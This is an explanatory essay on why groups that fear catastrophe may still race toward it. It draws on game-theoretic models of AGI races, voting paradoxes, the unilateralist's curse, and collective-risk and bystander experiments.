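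**Prize-sharing.** An agreement to give the country that comes second a share of the benefits would leave it with less reason to go first. With π at 0.9, I at 1 and D at 1,000, the share would have to be 49.8 percent for that reason to disappear. The required share is close to half for any large catastrophe, so the agreement would have to remove nearly all the advantage of winning. It would also have to bind a winner whose AGI might have made it far more powerful than anyone trying to enforce the agreement.

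### How sure a party must be that the race will go on

The cancellation depends on the assumption in Tan's payoffs that if one country waits, its rival deploys, so the waiting country faces the same catastrophe. He does not include the case in which neither deploys.

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to deploy a technology or wait. If either deploys, there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000. Otherwise the side that deployed wins 10 and the other gets nothing. The expected value of deploying is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −91. The value of waiting depends on how likely the rival is to deploy.

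| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Deploying, loss of 1,000 | Waiting, loss of 1,000 | Deploying, loss of 10,000 | Waiting, loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −91 | 0 | −991 | 0 |
| 50% | −91 | −50 | −991 | −500 |
| 91% | −91 | −91 | −991 | −910 |
| 100% | −91 | −100 | −991 | −1,000 |

If the rival is certain to deploy, the size of the loss cancels out, and going first is better by 9 whether the loss is 1,000 or 10,000. If there is any doubt about the rival, the size of the loss matters. With a loss of 1,000, deploying is the better choice only for someone who is more than 91 percent sure that the rival will deploy anyway. With a loss of 10,000, that threshold rises to 99.1 percent. A larger catastrophe therefore deters people unless they are almost certain that the rival will deploy whatever they do.

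Tan acknowledges this restriction. His game begins with the race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. For comparison, he works out a nuclear standoff in which a country that holds back survives. D does not cancel in that case, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Deterrence therefore fails in his model of the race because he assumes that waiting does not prevent the catastrophe.

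People often express this assumption as the replacement argument, which says that if I do not do it, someone else will, so my doing it changes nothing. In the example, waiting is still the better choice by a margin of 11 for a person who is 80 percent sure of being replaced, even though that may feel certain enough to settle the matter. The belief can also be self-fulfilling. Two governments may each deploy because they expect the other to, which makes both expectations correct.

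The more competitors there are, the easier it is to be certain that at least one will deploy. If ten rivals decide independently and each has a 21 percent chance of deploying, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one will. Agreement is also harder with ten rivals than with one, because a government has to persuade nearly all of them.

### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, treats the rival's conduct as a choice. Two countries decide at the same time whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting precautions. One of them is certain to develop AGI first and receive a benefit A, while the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its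 chance rises and its rival's falls to x. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss c from the added danger.

A country that accelerates while its rival is careful gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 more than coming second and that x is 20 percent. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 3. The table shows the country's net gain.

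| Cost of the danger | Gain from accelerating if the rival is careful | Gain from accelerating if the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | +3 |
| 100 | −97 | +3 |

When the cost is 2, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and bear the cost, and neither improves its chance of winning. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 100, a country that is sure its rival will hold back does better by holding back too, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that slows down alone still faces the danger and is more likely to lose. This is a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

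The last column contains Tan's result. Once the rival accelerates, the gain is 3 however large the loss from the danger, because that loss cancels out. The two papers therefore agree about what to do against a rival that is certain to race, but they differ on whether to treat the racing as fixed or as something each side could still change. Abraham and colleagues also make restraint easy in one respect, by assuming that careful development carries none of the added danger and still produces AGI, so two careful countries delay the prize without giving it up.

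A 2026 essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines restraint as nobody building the technology. Restraint is then stable if the risk of doom is high enough to make building alone a bad bet. That risk must exceed 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad.

The choice between these two versions matters when leaders dread defeat. Abraham and colleagues assume that someone will build AGI, so a careful country still has a 50 percent chance of coming second. If coming second were a disaster, with A − B equal to 1,000 instead of 10, a country that accelerated alone would gain 300, more than the 100 it would lose, and the coordination game would become a prisoner's dilemma again. In the essay's version, neither country wins or loses if both hold back, so fear of losing gives neither a reason to break a pause that the other is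 keeping. Leaders who fear defeat as much as death can therefore still agree not to build a technology, but they will find it much harder to agree to develop it slowly.

The two games also describe people with different attitudes to the danger. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country would accelerate even if it knew that its rival would not. It accepts the danger to gain an advantage, as Jones's planner does for growth, and only an enforceable agreement would stop it. In the coordination game, a country races because it expects its rival to race, and it would stop if it were sure that the rival had stopped. The more strongly people want to survive, the more likely they are to be in the coordination game, unless they dread defeat almost as much as catastrophe. In that game, competition can explain the race only if something keeps the rivals from trusting each other to hold back.

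Other recent models reach different conclusions about the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth but that the two countries' incentives lead them to sabotage each other. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, summarises work by Roussel and colleagues (2026) in which a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. The summary leaves open whether the necessary conditions hold today. The disagreement is mostly about the models' inputs. Nobody has measured how leaders weigh defeat against extinction, and small changes in that weighting determine which game they are playing.

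*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides AI companies' incentive to race into impatience, the harm their risks impose on others, and the contest for first place. An impatient company would therefore still hurry somewhat even if it had no rivals.

### Seeing and trusting the rival

The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask what could still keep two such companies from stopping. In their model, each company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and the more advanced technology determines the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. While the risk is low, each company keeps developing its technology regardless of what the other does. Once the risk is high enough, each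 wants to stop if the other stops too.

If each company can see at once that the other has stopped, they do not race past this point. A company can stop first because it knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If the news arrives slowly, the company that stopped loses ground while the danger continues, and both may race until disaster strikes. The greater the danger, the slower the news can be without leading to this outcome. This is the opposite of Tan's conclusion, because here a company can influence what its rival does.

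A company that can see whether its rival has stopped may still keep racing if it suspects that the rival never will. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a very dangerous technology. If their unit of time is a year, each year of racing carries about a 63 percent chance of disaster. When news of a stop takes a little over a year to arrive on average, their formulas imply that racing to disaster is the only outcome if each company is more than about 88 percent sure that its rival will never stop. With more trust than that, two sensible companies may still race on, but the chance of their doing so forever falls quickly as trust grows. The threshold is close to the 91 percent in the simpler example only by coincidence, since the inputs are unrelated. In both cases, people who would lose heavily from a disaster have to be very pessimistic about their rivals before racing makes sense.

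Faster news about a rival does not always help. With it, a side loses less by stopping first, but it also loses less by continuing until the rival has proved that it has stopped. At moderate levels of trust, the temptation to continue can ruin a plan to stop together.

Companies in that model can only stop permanently. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, lets them slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible only when the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is intermediate, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, racing is no longer stable. A company in the lead can reduce the danger by itself for a while, because the risk depends on the most advanced system and its rival needs time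 to catch up. Abraham and colleagues give neither country this power, which helps explain why racing always remains possible in their model.

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about lost profits, and they would hold back more readily if they also counted the harm to everyone else. But they hold back less readily if each can hide its newest systems for a time. The longer a company can hide them, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, which makes it more profitable to break their understanding to hold back.

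## How votes, delegation and lone actors separate a group's choice from its members' wishes

The models of competition treat each country or company as a single party with one set of beliefs and aims. But a country decides through elections and officials, and a company through its board. Some technologies need no joint decision, because any one of many people could go ahead alone. So a group's choice may reveal little about what most of its members believe or want, even if the group has no rivals and nobody in it is irrational.

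### Majorities for every reason to stop, and a majority to continue

Suppose that three people vote on a dangerous project and on the reasons for stopping it.

| Voter | The project could well kill everyone | A project that could well kill everyone must stop | So this project must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

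B sees the danger but thinks the benefits are worth it, like the planner in Jones's models. C would stop any project that dangerous but doubts that this one is. Each voter is consistent, yet a majority accepts each reason for stopping, and a majority votes to continue.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates the discursive dilemma with a question of workplace safety. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. One doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the guard would work, and the third cannot bear the loss of pay. All three therefore vote against the guard, even though two of the three accept each reason for buying it.

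A and B both believe in the danger, but B accepts the gamble and votes to continue the project. The third voter, who does not believe in the danger, also votes to continue, and together they outvote A. The majority for continuing therefore does not show that most voters disbelieve in the danger or that most accept the gamble.

Two of the three voters in the example want the project to continue, and it does, so the example does not show that voting overrides the majority's wishes about the project itself.

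A better voting rule would not remove the problem. List and Pettit consider rules that accept any combination of consistent individual opinions, count everyone equally and treat every proposition alike. They prove that no such rule can guarantee that the group will reach a judgment on every question, avoid contradicting itself and accept whatever follows from its other judgments.

How often majorities contradict themselves depends on how opinions are distributed. List (2001) calculates in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* that if every consistent set of opinions is equally likely, the contradiction arises 9.4 percent of the time among three voters and about 25 percent of the time in large groups. Small changes in the distribution can greatly change that frequency. Suppose that each voter has a 20 percent chance of thinking like B and a 20 percent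 chance of thinking like C. If the chance of thinking like A is 49 percent, a group of 1,001 people has a 74 percent chance of contradicting itself, and that chance approaches certainty as the group grows. If the chance of thinking like A is 51 percent, the group has a 26 percent chance of contradicting itself, which falls towards zero as the group grows.

In a large electorate, the contradiction arises when most people accept each premise but fewer than half accept both. If 70 percent accept each premise and the two opinions are unrelated, only 49 percent accept both, so the project continues. If the people who see the danger are also the ones who would refuse to run it, more voters accept both and the project stops. A survey would therefore have to report how many people hold both opinions.

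The published version of List's paper, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, suggests that the contradiction is likely under plausible conditions. Relatively few examples are known from the US Supreme Court, whose judges publish their reasons. Cohen's *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* reports that scholars had found up to twenty, and adds eleven of a new kind. In one case from 1998, a former coal company challenged a law that made it pay for retired miners' health care. Four of the nine judges thought the law took the company's property unlawfully, and a fifth thought it denied the company due process. A majority rejected each objection, but the company won by five votes to four. Parliaments and cabinets seldom vote separately on their reasons, so similar cases there would be much harder to count.

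### Whether a society has preferences at all

Individualists hold that only a society's members believe or want anything, and that "the country wants safety" is shorthand for facts about those people. They can point out that majority preferences may not even rank the options coherently. In Condorcet's paradox, which List compares with the discursive dilemma, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

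Suppose three voters must decide whether to stop a project, continue it slowly or continue it at full speed. The first ranks the options in that order. The second puts slow development first, full speed second and stopping last. The third puts full speed first, stopping second and slow development last, perhaps because she thinks half-measures waste money. Two of the three prefer stopping to slow development, two prefer slow development to full speed, and two prefer full speed to stopping. If they vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the third will win. The chair who sets the order of votes can therefore decide the group's choice.

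Defenders of group agency reply that an organised institution is more than a crowd of voters, because its members and critics can require it to be consistent. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. When it considers cuts to other spending in September, people can demand an answer that fits its earlier promises. If the party has a way of keeping its judgments consistent, it can meet that demand, and it then has positions that it can defend, revise or go against.

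An institution can avoid such contradictions in several ways, but each has a drawback. It can vote only on the premises and accept what follows from them. In the example with A, B and C, it would then stop the project although two of the three want to continue. It can give one person the authority to settle contradictions, but its members then no longer count equally. Or it can require a larger majority. With three connected propositions, a group that endorses only what more than two-thirds of its members accept will never contradict itself. But A, B and C would then endorse nothing, because each majority among them is exactly two-thirds, and the project would continue or stop depending on which is the default.

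If an institution votes on the premises and then stops the project, defenders of group agency have a reason to call the decision the institution's own, since most members disagree with it. Individualists can answer that the decision came from people's votes under a rule that people chose. But both sides can agree that an institution contradicts itself if it formally accepts the two premises and continues the project. It would be unfair to accuse a population of the same contradiction if it never adopted a joint position.

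Consistency does not guarantee caution, because a government that wants to continue the project can also make its record consistent by withdrawing its finding that the project is dangerous. List shows that when both premises are true, voting on the premises is at least as likely to reach the correct conclusion as voting directly on the conclusion, and that the reverse holds when either premise is false. People who would rather stop a harmless project than continue a deadly one therefore have some reason to vote on the premises.

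### Delegates who answer to other pressures

Voters rarely decide directly whether a project continues. They elect officials, who have to consider which issues will lose them votes. About 90 percent of US citizens supported wider background checks for gun buyers after the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, but the measure failed in the Senate. Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2013), in *The U.S. Senate's failure to pass gun control legislation*, attribute this to voters having a single vote to judge a senator on many issues, which they care about to different degrees.

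Elections can favour a small minority over a large majority. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 voters want a dangerous project stopped, but only 2 percent of them would change their vote over it. The other 100 depend on the project for their jobs, and half of them would change their vote to protect it. A politician who promises to stop the project gains 18 votes and loses 50.

Senators' votes on gun control fit this explanation. Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2014) found in *Guns and Votes* that senators were more likely to vote against gun control when they were close to re-election. This held even when the researchers compared each senator only with his or her own earlier votes. Only Democrats changed sides this way, and only if the pro-gun group in their state was of intermediate size. Senators' beliefs about guns are unlikely to change as an election approaches, so these votes are poor evidence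 of what they believed.

Extinction may be an issue of the same kind. Americans in a study by Coleman and colleagues ranked it sixth out of eight issues, and they would probably not choose a senator because of it. But the evidence is about guns. The same logic could also favour safety if the people who feared extinction cared more intensely than those who profited from the project.

Company directors answer to shareholders. List and Pettit observe that directors often have implicit authority to keep a company's decisions coherent, though shareholders can revolt. The public would also suffer in any catastrophe but has no vote on the board. Even shareholders who fear a project may do nothing, because each owns too little of the company to change its course alone.

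### When everyone serves their own aims well

Delegates can also produce a bad result by being completely loyal. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) applies the prisoner's dilemma to lawyers. Each of two prisoners saves two years in jail by confessing, whatever the other does, so a loyal lawyer would tell either client to confess. If both lawyers do this, both clients serve ten years, but they would have served only two if both had stayed silent. Parfit adds that governments can harm all their citizens in the same way if each puts its own citizens first.

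Parfit calls such cases Each-We Dilemmas. Each person does what best achieves their own aims, but everyone's aims are less fully achieved than if nobody had done so. People need not be selfish for this to happen. In one of Parfit's examples, two strangers who cannot communicate each have four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. Both love their children and save one of their own, so two children survive when six could have.

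These dilemmas can arise when people have different aims, when their success depends partly on what others do, and when nobody's choice affects what the others choose. The last condition seldom holds between two governments that watch each other, as Parfit points out about the Cold War arms race. It holds more often among millions of people, because each has almost no influence on the others.

People with a single common aim cannot face an Each-We Dilemma. If everyone tried only to make humanity survive, an act that best served one person's aim would also serve everyone else's, though Parfit notes that people could still fail to coordinate. But people who want "survival" may want to protect their own lives, families or countries. Those aims differ from person to person, and pursuing them can endanger everybody.

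### When one mistaken actor is enough

People who share an aim can also disagree about the facts. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines what happens when any member of a group can act alone. One example is the grazier Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but one person's decision was enough to start a plague that destroyed large areas of farmland.

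Suppose that ten people can each launch a project that is in fact too dangerous, and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one proceeds is about 65 percent, even if all ten are careful and care only about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. A different rule for deciding would greatly change the result without changing anyone's beliefs or wishes.

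| Who decides | Chance that the dangerous project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Any one of the ten can proceed alone | 65% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides for everyone | 10% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | About 1 in 7,000 |
| All ten must agree | 1 in 10 billion |

These figures hold only if people make mistakes independently. If all ten people relied on the same flawed study, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance would be 10 percent under every rule. Requiring everyone to agree also lets one overcautious person block a good project. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse.

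The curse also affects who builds. Imagine ten laboratories that would each build a technology only if they put the risk of extinction below 5 percent. Their estimates are 1, 8, 10, 12, 15, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 44 percent. The average is 18 percent, but only the laboratory with the 1 percent estimate builds. An observer who says that experts see an 18 percent risk and build anyway has confused the average estimate of all ten laboratories with the estimate of the one that builds.

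More laboratories widen the gap, because as independent estimates are added, their average tends to move closer to the truth while the most optimistic one tends to move further from it. Selection can also begin long before anyone is ready to build. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who judge a project harmful may never acquire the ability to carry it out. A poll of people able to build would therefore miss many of those most worried about the danger.

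This selection for low estimates of the danger cannot explain everyone who builds AI, because some heads of AI companies have warned of extinction while developing the technology. They may tolerate more risk, or expect a rival to build it if they do not.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their evidence, defer to a group decision, or discount their own optimism. A person's decision to act makes a difference only if nobody else would have acted, so each should ask what the project is worth if all the others have judged it harmful. In their example, estimates of a project's value contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1.

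Critics think this advice would suppress useful dissent, and the online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* agrees. Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably opposed doing so. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that strong pressure to conform may once have made unilateral action too rare. The objection is weaker for projects that could cause extinction, because later successes cannot make up for extinction.

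They also suggest that a majority might have supported Ellsberg if outsiders had counted. If outsiders count, a vote among the few states or companies able to build a dangerous technology would not be enough to justify building it, because it would leave out nearly everyone at risk.

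## Experiments on groups that face a shared loss

In the models of racing and voting, people who want to survive can endanger themselves as a group. Researchers test whether real people do this by giving group members money that they may all lose unless enough of them pay to protect it. Most of these experiments use or adapt the collective-risk game, which the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008.

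### The collective-risk game

Six students receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds they decide separately whether to put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, and then see what the others paid. If the account holds at least €120 after the last round, they keep whatever they have left. If it holds less, they all lose their remaining money with a probability known from the start. An equal share of the target is €20, or €2 a round.

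| Chance of losing everything if the target is missed | Player's earnings if all pay €20 | Player's average earnings if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |

When the risk was 10 percent, players did better on average by keeping their money and taking the chance, so missing the target was no failure. Like Jones's planner, they accepted a small danger for a larger gain. At 50 percent, the two choices had the same average payoff. At 90 percent, each player could expect five times as much from reaching the target as from ignoring it, yet half the groups missed it. These players knew the odds and wanted to keep their money, so wanting to avoid a shared loss and believing the danger is real are not always enough to prevent it.

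Most groups missed the target by a small margin. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) call this the worst possible outcome, because the players pay for most of the protection and get none of it. In their computer simulations, in which successful strategies spread, high risks favoured players who paid nothing in the first half of the game and their full share in the second. These players usually reached the target, but a group that waits has little time to make up for a member who never pays.

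The failure rate can be lower than half, however. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, ran the 90 percent version with 324 participants at a public fair in Barcelona. Every group reached the target, and most paid more than they needed to in the early rounds. The participants were aged 11 to 73 and knew that the money they paid would go towards planting trees in the city, which may have made them more generous than the students.

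### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Milinski's players knew exactly how much safety would cost. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know this. They put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each €31, up to €11 of which they could spend on chips for the group. Each student could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group 5 cents, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15.

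Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. For others, the loss could be from €10 to €20, the threshold could be from 100 to 200 chips, or both were uncertain. Before contributing, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but both were non-binding. After everyone had contributed, a spinning wheel determined the unknown values.

| What the group did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average total proposed | Average total pledged | Average total paid |
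|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one player had paid far less than he or she had pledged. When the threshold was unknown, 16 of 20 groups bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80 percent. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

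Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each. A player who buys only 14 saves 95 cents, after subtracting the chip's 5-cent benefit, but loses €15 because the group falls one chip short. Each player therefore does best to buy 15 chips as long as the others do, which makes this a coordination game.

If the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the risk by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, or 20 cents with the 5-cent benefit, but an expensive chip costs €1. A selfish player therefore won't buy one, whatever the others do. Yet the same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group would do best to buy all 200. The uncertainty has turned the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. And if nobody buys expensive chips, the group cannot get past 100 chips, so the cheap ones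 don't lower the risk either.

The students were less selfish than this. They bought about eight chips each on average, and the most common choice was to buy exactly the ten cheap ones. But a group that bought only the 10-cent chips could not reach the range where safety began.

A follow-up tested how narrow the range must be. If it spans w chips, each chip within it cuts the risk by 1/w and is worth 15/w euros to its buyer. Buying an expensive chip pays only if

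15/w + 0.05 ≥ 1,

or when the range spans no more than 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared ranges on both sides of this line.

| Possible threshold | Groups that were certain to avoid the loss | Players who paid at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
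| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the threshold could lie anywhere from 145 to 155, the six groups that did not buy complete safety still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups and do not count as a replication.

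According to the formula, if players stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would rise to about 158 chips, and full payment would be stable even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Extinction is a far larger loss than €15, even relative to the cost of most precautions. A few powerful governments might therefore have reason to pay for safety even if they knew little about the threshold. A single citizen among millions still would not, because one person's contribution covers almost none of the range of possible thresholds.

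### Warnings that arrive halfway

Scientists may be able to locate a threshold more precisely as a society approaches it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether this kind of warning can help a group avoid a loss when it didn't know at first where the threshold was. The 240 participants, mostly young adults at an Australian university, played in groups of six, and each person had $40. A group that missed the threshold lost 90 percent of its remaining money.

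Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the latter received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

| Information about the threshold | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway | $109 | 38% |
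| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway | $124 | 61% |

The precise warning significantly raised payments in the second half of the game. The chance of avoiding the loss also rose, from 42 to 61 percent. This rise was not statistically significant, but with ten groups in each condition the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The vague warning did not help.

The groups that received no warning seem more likely to have accepted a gamble than to have tried and failed to cooperate. Complete safety would have cost each group all of its $240. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that even a perfectly cooperative group would have paid only about $107 and accepted a 56 percent chance of the loss, and these groups paid nearly that much.

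The behavior of the groups with the precise warning is harder to explain. They could have bought complete safety for $132, only $2 a person more than an equal share of $120, and this would have been best for the group. Only two of the ten did. Free-riding accounts for part of the shortfall, since selfish players would have stopped at about $125. But it doesn't explain why these groups proposed totals of around $120, which would have left a 50 percent chance of the loss, when proposing more would have cost them nothing. They seem to have treated the middle of the range as the threshold.

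*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), a theoretical study, models players who can pay to learn where the threshold lies. It finds that this option makes groups more successful in some conditions and less successful in others.

### Communication, group size and unequal wealth

Even simple messages can help a group. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020) had 351 students in Kunming, China, play with a 50 percent risk of loss. In some groups, players could answer up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target, and see one another's answers.

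| Players in the group | Success without messages | Success with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | just over 50% | over 90% |
| 7 | over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | around 10% | around 20% |

The messages were not binding and changed nobody's payoff, but they kept players from giving up. Groups without messages tended to stop paying when they fell behind, whereas groups with messages kept trying, and those that failed usually came close. Wang and colleagues found nearly the same success rates in northern China and among volunteers from 33 nations. Larger groups succeeded less often, which is discouraging for a danger that involves nearly 200 states, although no experiment of this kind has had close to that many players.

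Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) found in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* that unequal wealth makes agreement harder. They fixed what each of their 240 students paid in the first three rounds, so that in half the groups three players had €40 left when they began choosing their own payments and the other three had €28. The risk of loss was 50 percent, and some groups could twice announce what they intended to pay.

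| | No pledges | Non-binding pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These numbers are small, and chance could account for some of the differences, but the players' conduct shows more clearly what went wrong. In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich paid more from the first free round and had made up the whole difference by the end. In the groups that failed, the rich did not make up the difference, and the poor did not pay extra to compensate. When asked afterwards, 90 percent of the poor players but only 62 percent of the rich agreed that the rich should contribute more.

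A group can fail even if all its members do what they consider fair. Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, asked 240 online participants before the game what richer and poorer players ought to pay. The amounts they named were too small to reach the target, although they had just answered a question about how much it required. In groups that succeeded, the poor often gave a larger share of their money than the rich. In the Barcelona experiment, the poorest players gave about 71 percent and the richest about 47 percent.

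### Proposals, pledges and payments

Barrett and Dannenberg's students pledged and paid almost the same amounts as they had proposed when they knew the threshold. Those who did not know it proposed more than the other groups, pledged slightly less than they had proposed, and paid about half of what they had pledged. Their questionnaire answers suggest that they used proposals to get others to pay. Groups facing a wide range in the Australian experiment also proposed more than they pledged and pledged more than they paid.

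Barrett and Dannenberg compare this with climate negotiations. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments recognised a limit of 2°C of warming but pledged emission cuts too small to stay within it. The experiment suggested that governments might not make even those cuts. Hurlstone and colleagues make the same comparison with the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which governments again pledged less than their common goal required.

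The students understood the game and its probabilities, and the same kind of students paid in full when they knew the threshold, so the low payments don't show that they doubted the loss. The climate comparison is weaker, because governments can fall short for many other reasons, such as a change of leader or resistance from an industry. The experimenters could change what players knew about the threshold and see the effect, which nobody can do with the climate. Tavoni and colleagues add that many effects of warming will arrive gradually and that countries will suffer unequally, whereas in the game the loss comes all at once and players face the same risk.

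The students in these experiments also differ from governments. They play anonymously for about an hour with their own winnings, while governments negotiate for decades, spend other people's money and can punish one another. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding such punishments, like the trade restrictions that enforced the treaty protecting the ozone layer, because they work even if nobody knows where the threshold is. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) describes a version in which 18 players form six "countries" of three. This is closer to a negotiation between states, though still far from one between states with parliaments and armies.

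### Experiments about AI races

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closer than the collective-risk game to the situation of developers in a technology race, who create a danger instead of paying to remove one. Its 338 participants played in pairs as rival companies. Unsafe development moved a company forward 1.5 steps a round instead of one and brought a higher immediate payoff, but it raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out the company's earnings.

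The researchers, Fernández Domingos and Han, had predicted that participants would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either. Participants' responses to falling behind and to a rival's last move fit the competition explanation, but the researchers found these responses only in exploratory analyses after their predictions had failed. The setback hit only a company that had taken risks and had won or tied the race, so no company could ruin its rival. The experiment therefore tests how people gamble with their own money under competition, but it does not show whether they would hold back to prevent a shared catastrophe.

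Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had five language models play Milinski's game in place of people, with six copies of the same model in each group. Four of the five paid roughly an equal share at every risk above zero, and four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying could only cost them money. People in the original game responded strongly to the level of risk, so these results are not evidence about human behaviour. They matter more for people who might let AI models make such decisions for them. In groups that mixed two models, when the other players paid exactly their fair share, a single player that stopped paying in the last round often made the group miss the target.

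## Experiments on the spreading of responsibility

Players in the collective-risk game knew that they faced a loss and that only their group could prevent it. Outside the laboratory, people often have to work out whether there is a danger, and then whether it is up to them to act. Social psychologists began to study both problems in the 1960s, and in one experiment the participants themselves seemed to be in danger.

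### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which people filled in questionnaires while smoke streamed into the room through a wall vent. Some participants sat alone, some in groups of three, and some with two confederates of the experimenters. According to a Macmillan textbook, the confederates glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires. The online essay *Bystander Apathy* gives the results.

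| Who was in the room | How often a participant reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant alone | 75% |
| Three participants | 38% |
| One participant and two passive confederates | 10% |

The 38 percent was three groups out of eight, according to a textbook hosted by Central New Mexico Community College. In the other five, nobody said anything even when smoke had filled the room. If each of three people had an independent 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke, someone would have done so in 98 percent of groups. A fire would have hurt the participants themselves, so indifference to other people cannot explain why they stayed.

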